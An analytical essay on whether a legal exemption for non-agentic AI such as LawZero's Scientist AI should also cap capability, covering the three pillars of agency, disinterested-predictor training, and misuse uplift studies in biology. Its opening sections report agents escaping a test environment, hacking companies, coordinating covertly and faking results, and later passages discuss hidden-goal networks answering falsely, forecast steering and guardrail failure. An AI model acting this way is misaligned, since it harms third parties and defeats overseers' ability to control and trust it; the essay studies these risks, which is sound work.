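# Should an exemption for non-agentic AI also limit how capable the exempted systems may be?

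## What the exemption would permit, and the two ways to write it

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. It can browse the web, write and run programs, send messages and continue for many steps without a person approving each one. Other AI systems only answer questions, as a weather model does when it gives the chance of rain. Some people who want legal limits on agents would exempt these question-answering systems, and this is called a non-agentic exemption. Scientist AI would benefit most from such an exemption. It is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the non-profit LawZero for a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without goals of its own. Its designers want it to be highly intelligent and name no point at which it should stop improving. The drafter of an exemption therefore has to decide whether lack of agency is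 enough reason to permit a system however capable it becomes, or whether the exemption also needs a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable a permitted system may be.

### Why limits on agents are under discussion

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did this to score higher on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month later METR, a research institute that studies AI agents, published an independent investigation. It found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the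 Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

The July agents were working on a hacking task, so the episode is an uncertain guide to ordinary use. But the break-ins did happen, and every harmful step in them was an action: leaving the test environment, posting a message, entering someone else's computer. A system that could only output a probability could not have taken any of those steps by itself.

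On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement entitled “Pacing the Frontier”. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development, should that ever become necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wanted tools to “deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development” (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development overlaps with agentic AI but is not the same thing. A question-answering system that helped engineers design better models could fall under such a limit even if it never acted in the world. Helping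 to build smarter AI is one of the main uses that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, foresee for Scientist AI.

On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio offered a set of hypotheses tracing the year's incidents to the way companies train their models. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which people produced while pursuing their own goals. They then train it by trial and error to complete tasks and win raters' approval. If these hypotheses hold, Bengio expects the misbehaviour to grow more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles of training.

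On that diagnosis, the trouble comes from systems that pursue goals by acting, so there is no obvious reason to limit systems that do neither. This is the simplest case for an exemption. The political case is that an exemption could make global coordination easier. Bengio and colleagues describe companies and states as locked in a race that only such coordination can end, and they hope it will come more easily if people can get many of the benefits of AI from safer systems. They offer no evidence for this beyond its plausibility, and Bengio himself granted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents with goals, which is a reason to doubt it. An exemption makes a limit easier to accept only for those who would take a predictor instead of an agent. A laboratory that wants to know which compound to test next might do so, but a firm that wants software to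 run its accounts would not.

### The three pillars of agency

An exemption for non-agentic AI needs a definition of agency. In the Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the three pillars of agency are affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and each is a matter of degree.

A system's affordances are the actions available to it. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. By this definition, a very intelligent person with locked-in syndrome, which paralyses the body but leaves the mind intact, has no affordances.

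Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes in the world and act towards them. A chess program has it, because its moves favour winning over losing. The boundary is finer than that example suggests, and Bengio and colleagues draw it with a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories. Suppose a classifier estimates whether a scan shows a tumour, and its designers train it with the usual logarithmic score. If the true chance of a tumour is t and the program reports p, its expected score is

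t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals t. The best the program can do is report the true chance, so it has no preference between tumour and no tumour. Now let the designers count the tumour cases double. The expected score becomes

2t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p),

and the best report is p = 2t/(1 + t). A scan with an even chance of showing a tumour now gets a report of two in three. The training has tilted the answers towards one outcome for a reason unrelated to the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues count that tilt as a preference. There may be good medical grounds for it. But both programs print a single probability, so an inspector who looked only at the form of the output would put them in the same class.

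Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. A self-driving car has a wide range of actions and a destination to reach, but its knowledge covers little besides roads. Bengio and colleagues accept that such narrow agents might operate safely, because their limited knowledge leaves less scope for dangerous plans. Scientist AI, by contrast, is designed to have broad intelligence and as little as possible of the other two pillars.

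They claim that a system needs all three pillars to cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it, and that removing one pillar would therefore deal with most of that risk. The phrase “a matter of degree” is awkward for anyone drafting a rule, since a legal exemption either covers a system or does not. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls a system agentic “to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars”. The claims for the design have also softened a little. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that their proposal eliminates goal-directedness and greatly reduces affordances, while Fornasiere and colleagues write of a “marked lack” of goal-directedness and “circumscribed” affordances.

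If a system's goals and affordances were exactly zero, extra intelligence would have nothing to serve. If they are merely small, extra intelligence may make the system more agentic, because intelligence is itself one of the three pillars of agency. Neither work gives a formula for combining the three, so the size of this effect is unknown. But because a ceiling on capability would limit one of the pillars, it is more relevant to a rule about agency than it first appears.

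### What Scientist AI is

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model produces theories, in the form of cause-and-effect statements, that would explain a set of observations. An inference machine then answers questions in the light of those theories. It takes a question X together with a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y. Each theory T carries a weight, which is proportional to how well the theory fits the data multiplied by how simple it is, and the answer is the weighted average over all theories:

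P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T), summed over every theory T.

Suppose two theories explain how a new drug works. One has a weight of 0.8 and implies a 10 per cent chance of liver damage, and the other has a weight of 0.2 and implies a 90 per cent chance. The inference machine should return 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A system that used only the higher-weighted theory would return 0.10, and a doctor who relied on it would underestimate the risk by more than half.

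Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the average. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried such methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a small network to write out, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale the methods up. In the short term, they would further train an existing frontier model to serve as a guardrail, a system that estimates the harm of a proposed answer or action and blocks it above a set level of risk. The first systems to claim a non-agentic exemption could therefore contain a model originally trained to imitate human text, and Bengio considers that training one of two sources of misbehaviour in agents.

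LawZero's later account keeps the aim but arranges the parts differently. An estimator outputs only probabilities. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, it is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. The estimator cannot produce hypotheses or explanations, so LawZero adds a generator that does. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the generator to be neutral. It may produce misleading arguments, provided that the estimator assesses them and that the generator's output goes no further without the estimator's approval. They compare this to proof systems in mathematics, where a limited but reliable checker can make good use of a powerful, untrusted source.

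A strict predictor answers questions with probabilities and takes no other action. The estimator fits that description, but the complete Scientist AI goes beyond it because it includes a generator that composes explanations. LawZero also considers agency legitimate in the scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that can supply goals, memory, tools or repeated calls, so long as the agency is explicit and people can audit the code. An exemption therefore has to specify which parts it covers. Exempting only the estimator would leave open the status of the system people will actually use, while exempting the whole assembly would require the drafter to judge the agency of the scaffolding too.

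### The two rules

Rule A permits any system that lacks agency, however capable it is. Rule B permits such a system only while its capability stays below a ceiling. Both rules treat agents the same way and depend on the same test for agency, with the difficulties just described. They differ only on non-agentic systems whose capability reaches the ceiling.

Neither rule is a complete system of regulation. Rule A frees a predictor from the limits on agents, but a government could still decide who may use it, or prosecute someone who used its answers to build a weapon. Controlling access may therefore answer some objections to Rule A without a ceiling. The drafter of Rule B would still have to choose what to measure, such as the computation used in training or the system's test scores.

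The main proposals do not frame the choice in these terms, so we have to infer which rule each one fits. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero set no limit on how intelligent Scientist AI may become but want access to it restricted and regulated, which is close to Rule A. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would give the makers of "passive" systems a safe harbour from the strictest legal liability but hold every system, passive or not, under one cap on computation, which amounts to Rule B. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty between the United States, China and other states for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap the training of all AI systems, with exceptions for narrow applications.

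MIRI's position is the furthest from LawZero's. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) permits uses including medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and does not list lack of agency as grounds for an exception. A narrow agent could therefore qualify, while a general predictor of the kind LawZero wants to build would have to stay under the cap.

Aguirre's scheme is closer to a non-agentic exemption, but its wording is stricter than the three pillars suggest. To count as passive, a system must be very limited in its ability to act or to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, “even under modest modification”. The test therefore also covers what somebody could turn the system into with a little work, whereas the pillars describe only the system as it stands. Developers of passive systems would still face oversight. A system strong in generality and intelligence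 but weak in autonomy would need registration before training and, before release, a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.

All of these are proposals, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is already law, classifies systems by risk. According to Aguirre's summary, it prohibits some systems, regulates high-risk ones, and imposes transparency rules or no duties on low-risk ones. On that description, lack of agency would help a predictor only if it lowered the predictor's risk class. The exemption Aguirre mentions is for military AI and depends on who uses a system, regardless of its design.

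Rules A and B would treat the following hypothetical system differently. Suppose a national laboratory runs a general scientific predictor. It accepts a statement from any field of science and returns the probability that it is true, and it forecasts better than any team of human experts. It keeps no memory between queries. It has no tools, so it cannot search the web, run code or operate equipment. The laboratory's staff type in the queries and decide what to do with the answers. For example, a chemist might enter the claim that a certain compound binds to a certain protein at body temperature, and receive 0.83.

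This predictor has about as few affordances as a useful machine can have, since it can only return a number. Its goal-directedness is also low, assuming the laboratory trained it with an untilted score like the first of the two above. Bengio and colleagues add that a system needs some persistent state to pursue a goal, and this one cannot store a goal between queries. But it is more intelligent than any system that now exists.

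Rule A permits the laboratory predictor and would also permit a far better successor. Under Rule B, the answer depends on the ceiling, and one set at the level of the best human teams would exclude the predictor. MIRI's inspectors would look at the computation used to train it and would very probably refuse it, because Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the computation used for many near-frontier models of 2025. The example favors Rule A by assuming that the laboratory's engineers got the training right and that the predictor actually has no goals.

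## What the absence of agency secures, and what it leaves open

The laboratory predictor looks harmless because the example gives it no goals. Rule A depends on engineers being able to make that true of real systems, and to keep it true as the systems become more intelligent. Bengio and LawZero do not argue against a ceiling as such, but their proposals contain the parts of a strong argument against one:

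1. An AI system can cause a loss of control only if it combines affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.
2. Taking away any one of the three therefore removes most of the risk.
3. Engineers can hold a predictor's affordances and goal-directedness close to zero, however intelligent it becomes.
4. Its intelligence can therefore rise freely while the risk of losing control stays low.
5. Loss of control is the main reason for limiting agents, so an exemption for predictors needs no ceiling.

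Bengio and colleagues credit the AI researcher David Krueger with the idea that removing one pillar is enough. The idea works well for familiar scenarios such as an AI resisting shutdown, because a system that prefers no outcome has no reason to resist and a system that cannot act has no means to.

It is less certain that engineers can keep the other two pillars low at any level of intelligence, because intelligence affects them. Bengio and colleagues grant that an AI sealed inside a computer still has some affordances, since it can influence its operators, and that skills such as persuasion give it a wider range of actions. The laboratory predictor can only print a number, but if a health ministry acted on its numbers without checking them, they would determine where staff and money go. People are more likely to rely on the predictor this way as it improves. Bengio and colleagues restrict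 both pillars so that the system stays safe if one restriction fails. At high capability, the limit on affordances protects less, so the case for Rule A depends mostly on keeping goals out.

### Training that gives a predictor no goals

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show how training could do that. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no preference about the effects of its answers.

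Bengio and colleagues begin with a step they call contextualization, in which software rewrites each source in the training data as a record of who said what, when and where. A forum post claiming that a compound lowers blood pressure becomes the statement that a certain user made that claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are still stated as facts. The predictor then has to estimate whether the user's claim is true. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that would account for the record, which must always include the claim itself. If the compound really does lower blood pressure, that one fact accounts for a clinical trial, a textbook entry and thousands of posts at once, so training should favour it over learning the habits of each writer.

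Contextualization is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the writers' goals along with their knowledge. A language model that trains on the sentence "I do not want to be switched off" learns to produce such sentences. After contextualization, the sentence is only evidence about the person who wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, while their predictor would learn more about the people who make it.

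Outside mathematics and formal science, though, nearly all text would turn into reports of what somebody said. The predictor would seldom be trained on a plain statement of fact about history or politics, and it might learn to treat "X is true" as another way of writing "people say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer trains the predictor in every field, because each report requires the predictor to assign a probability to the underlying claim. They regard this as a premise that experiments still have to test. They have specified what the rewriting software must achieve but have not yet supplied it.

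The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that come from averaging over all theories, weighted by fit and simplicity. Its training score is zero when it gives exactly those probabilities and positive otherwise. Such answers count as honest because they depend only on the records, the starting assumptions and the range of theories considered, not on what happens after someone reads them. An honest answer can still be wrong. If a drug damages the liver but the records show no sign of it, the posterior will be reassuring, and so will a perfectly trained predictor's answer.

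The most important restriction is consequence invariance. No part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as milder practices such as saving several versions of a predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including those of its own answers. Training penalises a forecast for departing from the posterior, never for leading to a bad outcome.

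The condition also has a mathematical version. If the starting assumptions treat two futures as equally likely, swapping their labels must not change a consequence-invariant predictor's answer. In one example, a number moves a step up or down each turn, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that favoured a target of +5 would bias its forecasts to push the number up from below and down from above. Swapping up and down turns this into steering towards −5, which is a different policy, so the condition excludes it. Steering towards zero is unchanged by the swap, so the condition allows it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the property only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway, and they concede that outsiders could hardly certify it from a system's answers.

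As with the two tumour classifiers, inspectors would therefore have to examine how the company trained its system, and they might have to look at more than one training run. The restriction applies to a single run, and records of what happened after release may enter the data for the next one as ordinary observations. If a company changed its training recipe after every release according to which forecasts had pleased its customers, over several generations it would be selecting predictors for their effects, even if each run obeyed the rule, and a proof about one run would not rule this out.

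### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, but the theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of that event, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, it raises the probability of the event by more than an agreed amount above that for a system that never answers. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor, it could fail if the predictor repeatedly underestimated harm at just the points where a harmful plan depends on an answer getting through.

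Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by training score, so that the members of a band are about equally far from the honest posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

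The theorem holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C times its initial share, which was at most R. The average over the bands is therefore at most C × R. With invented values of one in a billion for R and a thousand for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C could reach a billion with the same R, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would exclude no probability.

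Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is algebra once one grants a limit on C. The important question is whether C and R are both small. For C, they rely on consequence invariance, under which training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could then concentrate on such predictors only through an accidental link with accuracy or another feature it responds to. They also assume that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions, and that the honest posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. The theorem also measures harm by that posterior, so a predictor that misses a hazard does not count as dangerous if the records give no hint of it.

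A toy calculation shows why R might be small. Suppose a harmful plan needs twenty answers to pass the guardrail, and each time a random network has one chance in ten of giving the answer the plan needs while also underestimating its harm. If the errors are independent, the chance of all twenty is 10⁻²⁰. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. With one chance in a hundred per error, they get 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

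Both calculations depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. If one random network in a million misunderstands a single idea, for instance by treating slow-acting poisons as harmless, and all twenty answers depend on that idea, that network fails all twenty times. The chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a hundred trillion times greater than before. Such shared mistakes are likely in neural networks, because a network generalises by applying what it has learned from one question to others like it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate of rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary a great deal without much change in their score. They reply that a consistent misunderstanding would conflict with paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and that training would penalise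 the conflict. This is a reason to expect fewer shared mistakes, but it doesn't establish how many fewer.

The toy example also describes untrained networks, whose answers would rarely help a harmful plan. An accurate predictor gives useful answers all the time, so only the underestimate of harm is still unlikely. The theorem allows for this by comparing predictors with similar scores. But for a finished system, the relevant group consists of random networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained one. No one will find such a network by drawing at random, and Bengio and colleagues accept that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

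For the choice between Rules A and B, the most important number in the toy calculation is the twenty wrong answers a disaster needs. If it needed only three, the same calculation would give a probability of one in a thousand. The theorem covers harms that take many coordinated errors or a few very large ones, but not harm from a single honest mistake. People will trust a predictor more as it improves, and as they trust it with weightier decisions, a disaster may need fewer errors. This is an inference that nothing in the paper would settle. If it is right, rising capability could weaken the argument even if the predictor acquired no goals.

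### Whether more computation makes a predictor safer

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal makes a bolder claim, that Scientist AI becomes safer as well as more accurate with more computing power, while current AI systems tend to become more prone to deception. They reason that the predictor's training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and that extra computation brings the network closer to it. At that optimum, the network has no alternative answers to choose from, so it cannot pick one because it serves some purpose in the world. An agent trained for reward, by contrast, can often reach a high score in several ways, and cheating may be one of them, so extra computation may only help it cheat better.

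The most direct argument against a ceiling on computation is that it would leave developers further from the one solution that the designers consider safe. The 2026 paper includes a version of this claim as a fallback for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough training, the risk from the guarded predictor approaches the risk from the honest posterior behind the same guardrail, whatever the value of C. The fallback still assumes that the honest posterior would be safe.

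No real training run reaches the limit, however. For finite training, Bengio and colleagues rely on a property they call epistemic caution, which means avoiding overconfident answers. With a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor fails on a question if it reports less than 0.05 where the honest probability is above 0.1, or more than 0.95 where the honest probability is below 0.9. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof takes only a couple of lines once they assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask. The predictor may still give confident wrong answers to some questions at any stage of training, so they recommend wide safety margins, and no answer at all where the uncertainty is large.

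They also note that errors may not fall steadily on the way to the limit. A predictor that used ten times as much computation as another would probably be more accurate, but a regulator could not conclude from the theory that it was safer.

A harder case for the claim is a network that develops a goal during training and answers honestly except where a false answer would help it. This might barely affect the training score. If safety questions carry 1 per cent of the weight in training and the network answers one in ten thousand of them falsely, those answers account for a millionth of the total weight. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either reveal its purposes in its explanations, which people can audit, or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which would place it in the rare group that the theorem covers. They admit that a network might hold beliefs it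 cannot express in words, and that its explanations could omit these.

The reply therefore leads back to C and R. Bengio and colleagues list capability itself among the ordinary features through which training might accidentally concentrate danger. They expect the effect to be small, but Rule A depends on it being small at every level of capability, including levels not yet reached, and no one has yet measured it at any level.

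Even if the claim about computation is right, it doesn't extend to data. More computation brings a predictor closer to the posterior, but more data changes the posterior itself, so the claim gives no reason to oppose a ceiling on what a system knows. The claim also implies that the riskiest predictor is one whose developers stopped training too early. A regulator who accepted it might want a minimum standard of training before release, which is compatible with either rule.

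The press release for the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), makes the broader claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If the premises hold, this is true of hidden goals but not of safety in general, because accurate answers also help people who mean harm. LawZero itself excludes deliberate misuse from the argument.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

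A single best forecast is harder to define when publishing the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a trusted predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 50 per cent or less, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5 per cent. If it publishes more than 50 per cent, they withdraw their money and the real chance is 90 per cent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would therefore each be accurate once published. Scoring for accuracy does not determine which one to publish, so a system that wanted the bank to fail could publish 90 per cent and still be accurate.

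The problem belongs to an older debate about "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how people might control and use such a system. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of work as trying to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They want instead to train the system inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed an oracle that answers as if nobody would read the answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

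For the 2025 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar idea, asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect. For the bank this gives 5 per cent, which remains accurate after publication. But if a road will be jammed tomorrow unless drivers are warned, the forecast for a world without the predictor will be a jam. Drivers will read it and stay away, and the forecast will be wrong. The method protects against manipulation but makes forecasts less accurate, especially when people act on them.

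The later design trains the predictor only on questions of the form “if you published q, what would the probability be?”, for different values of q. Each has one correct answer. For the bank, it is 5 per cent when q is 30 per cent and 90 per cent when q is 70 per cent. The predictor is never trained to choose which number to publish. The scaffolding does that afterwards, by looking for a number that remains correct once it is public. If there are several, it applies a written rule that people can audit. The rule might prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which is 5 per cent here. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future. When no number remains correct, as with the road, the scaffolding can publish one that comes close.

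This removes the predictor's opportunity to steer, which was the main worry about oracles, but steering still happens openly in the scaffolding. If the scaffolding publishes 5 per cent because a failed bank is worse than a sound one, a designer's preference has helped decide what happens to the bank. Most people would accept that preference, but a legal test for lack of agency would have to specify whether such a rule counts as a goal. The method also needs accurate predictions of what would happen after publications that never take place, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. A capability ceiling would help only indirectly. Better forecasters are more likely to move markets, but a mediocre one with a large audience can also start a bank run.

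### Questions that ask for a plan

A predictor may have no goals, but the person using it usually does. Fornasiere and colleagues give “Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?” as an example of a proper question. Someone who asks it about fifty policies and picks the one with the highest probability has obtained a plan, even though the system had no preference among them. The system's lack of agency ensures that the plan serves the asker and no purpose of the system's own, but whether the plan is good depends on the asker.

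Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could make a predictor work as part of an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. They said that guardrails, security around the system, and law would have to deal with this, and did not claim that the design prevents it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe more specific safeguards for a public version. Users could ask questions only in the plain form reserved for facts, and could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

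The ban on questions about agents would rule out most questions in economics and politics, since they are about what people will do. It would also miss the fifty questions about emissions, none of which mentions an agent. The filter has to catch what the ban misses, but it is also a predictor, so its reliability depends on the same training. The safety of the public version therefore comes from restrictions on its use, which a government would have to add to Rule A.

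### An argument without a system

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and no trained predictor. Two months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero presents the paper as a foundation, with proposals for experiments to check its assumptions. One of these would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but Bengio and colleagues point out that finding none would not prove it, because the search could miss them.

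The safety case does not cover the systems most likely to arrive first. It applies to a predictor that starts from random weights and is trained only on contextualized data. LawZero's near-term guardrail would meet neither condition, because it would be an adapted frontier model. Bengio and colleagues now say that experiments with such adapted models could supply evidence about the approach, but that is much weaker support than having the theorem apply to them. A legislator who adopted Rule A because of the theorem would have to limit the exemption to predictors trained from scratch, which would exclude the near-term guardrail.

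The guarantee also covers only one predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several interact. They write that their results “do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system”. Their definitions allow scaffolding to consult an untrusted agent and use the predictor as a guardrail on that agent, and they note that the combination may be agentic even if the predictor is not. LawZero is already researching such agentic extensions.

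## Misuse: what a capable predictor gives a person who means harm

The case for disinterested training is about goals that a system might acquire for itself. A person who wants to hurt others already has a goal, as well as the physical ability to act, some money and perhaps a laboratory. If that person lacks knowledge, a predictor can supply it. The person's goal-directedness and affordances, combined with the predictor's intelligence, make up all three pillars of a dangerous agent. The danger remains even if the predictor has no agency at all and nobody builds it into an agent.

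Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee does not cover bad people who use the AI. One of LawZero's own examples has both good and bad uses. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking the predictor whether running a piece of source code would pose a security risk. A company would ask this before installing the code. An intruder could ask it about software the company already runs, and an honest predictor would give both of them the same answer.

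### Measuring uplift

Misuse uplift is the increase in a malicious person's chance of success that comes from using the system. If p₀ is the chance without the system and p₁ the chance with it, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 amateurs attempt a mass-casualty attack over ten years, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success using only search engines and textbooks. If a predictor raises that chance to 0.4 per cent, an uplift of 0.3 percentage points, the average number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose it also raises the chance for each of ten trained scientists working for a hostile group from 10 to 15 per cent. The scientists become only one and a half times as likely to succeed, compared with four times for the amateurs, but their uplift is 5 percentage points. Their average number of successes rises from 1 to 1.5, an increase nearly as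 large as the 0.6 from all 200 amateurs.

Most studies report ratios, because nobody can measure the chance of a real attack. A ratio of four means little without the baseline. The baseline, p₀, also changes over time, because it should account for any other AI system the person could use instead. The same predictor might give a large uplift one year and almost none a few years later, once other available systems are as good.

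The formula also leaves out how many people try. Biological attacks are very rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives one common explanation: the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will close this gap by giving malicious people of average ability access to greater intelligence. Some violent groups already use commercial chatbots. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for combat operations as well as propaganda.

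### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

The best evidence on amateurs is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

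The main measure was completion of all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots managed it (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). By the definition above, the measured uplift is −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The chatbot group did better at growing cells. In that group 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

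The trial was too small to settle the question because the tasks proved much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

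The chatbots answered questions while people did all the physical work, so they resembled a predictor more than an agent. Participants had two main difficulties. The chatbots often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, which a more capable predictor would do less often. Participants also struggled with the handiwork itself, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Better predictions would help less with the handiwork, but an agent that ran laboratory equipment might help with it. OpenAI has begun testing how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its models can carry out alone. A malicious novice therefore does lose one kind of help when the system is not an agent.

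The effect was much larger on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The study was small and participants knew which group they were in, but even the bottom of the interval is a large effect.

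Together, the studies suggest that AI had already greatly improved what novices could work out on a computer but had helped them much less in the lab. A predictor helps with the computer work. If its capability rises without limit, uplift for novices should grow until manual skill and materials are the main obstacles. Neither study can show how far away that point is.

A strict predictor returns a probability for a claim that somebody else must supply, and a novice often does not know which claims to test. The chatbots in both studies, by contrast, could suggest what to do. The generator in LawZero's full design can also produce hypotheses, so exempting the whole system would give novices more help than exempting the estimator alone.

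### Help for people who already know the field

An expert usually has more hypotheses than time to test them. OpenAI has a test of how well a model can help with almost exactly this problem. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives a hypothesis and the experiment's background, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The laboratory predictor that returned 0.83 for a compound and a protein does the same job.

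Suppose a scientist has twenty candidates, one of which works, and testing each takes a month. In random order, the search takes ten and a half months on average. If a predictor reliably ranks the right candidate among the first three, the search takes at most three months. The time saved is the same whether the scientist is looking for a vaccine or a weapon, and it grows with the predictor's accuracy.

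Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how dangerous such help has become. As it described them in September 2026, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could substitute for experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. In June, Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model above the CB-1 threshold and below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

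Anthropic was judging its own products, so the placing warrants some caution. The definitions matter more for the choice between Rules A and B. Mythos 5 can work as an agent, but both thresholds are defined by the help a person receives. A predictor that takes no actions would still cross CB-2 if it answered questions as well as a rare expert.

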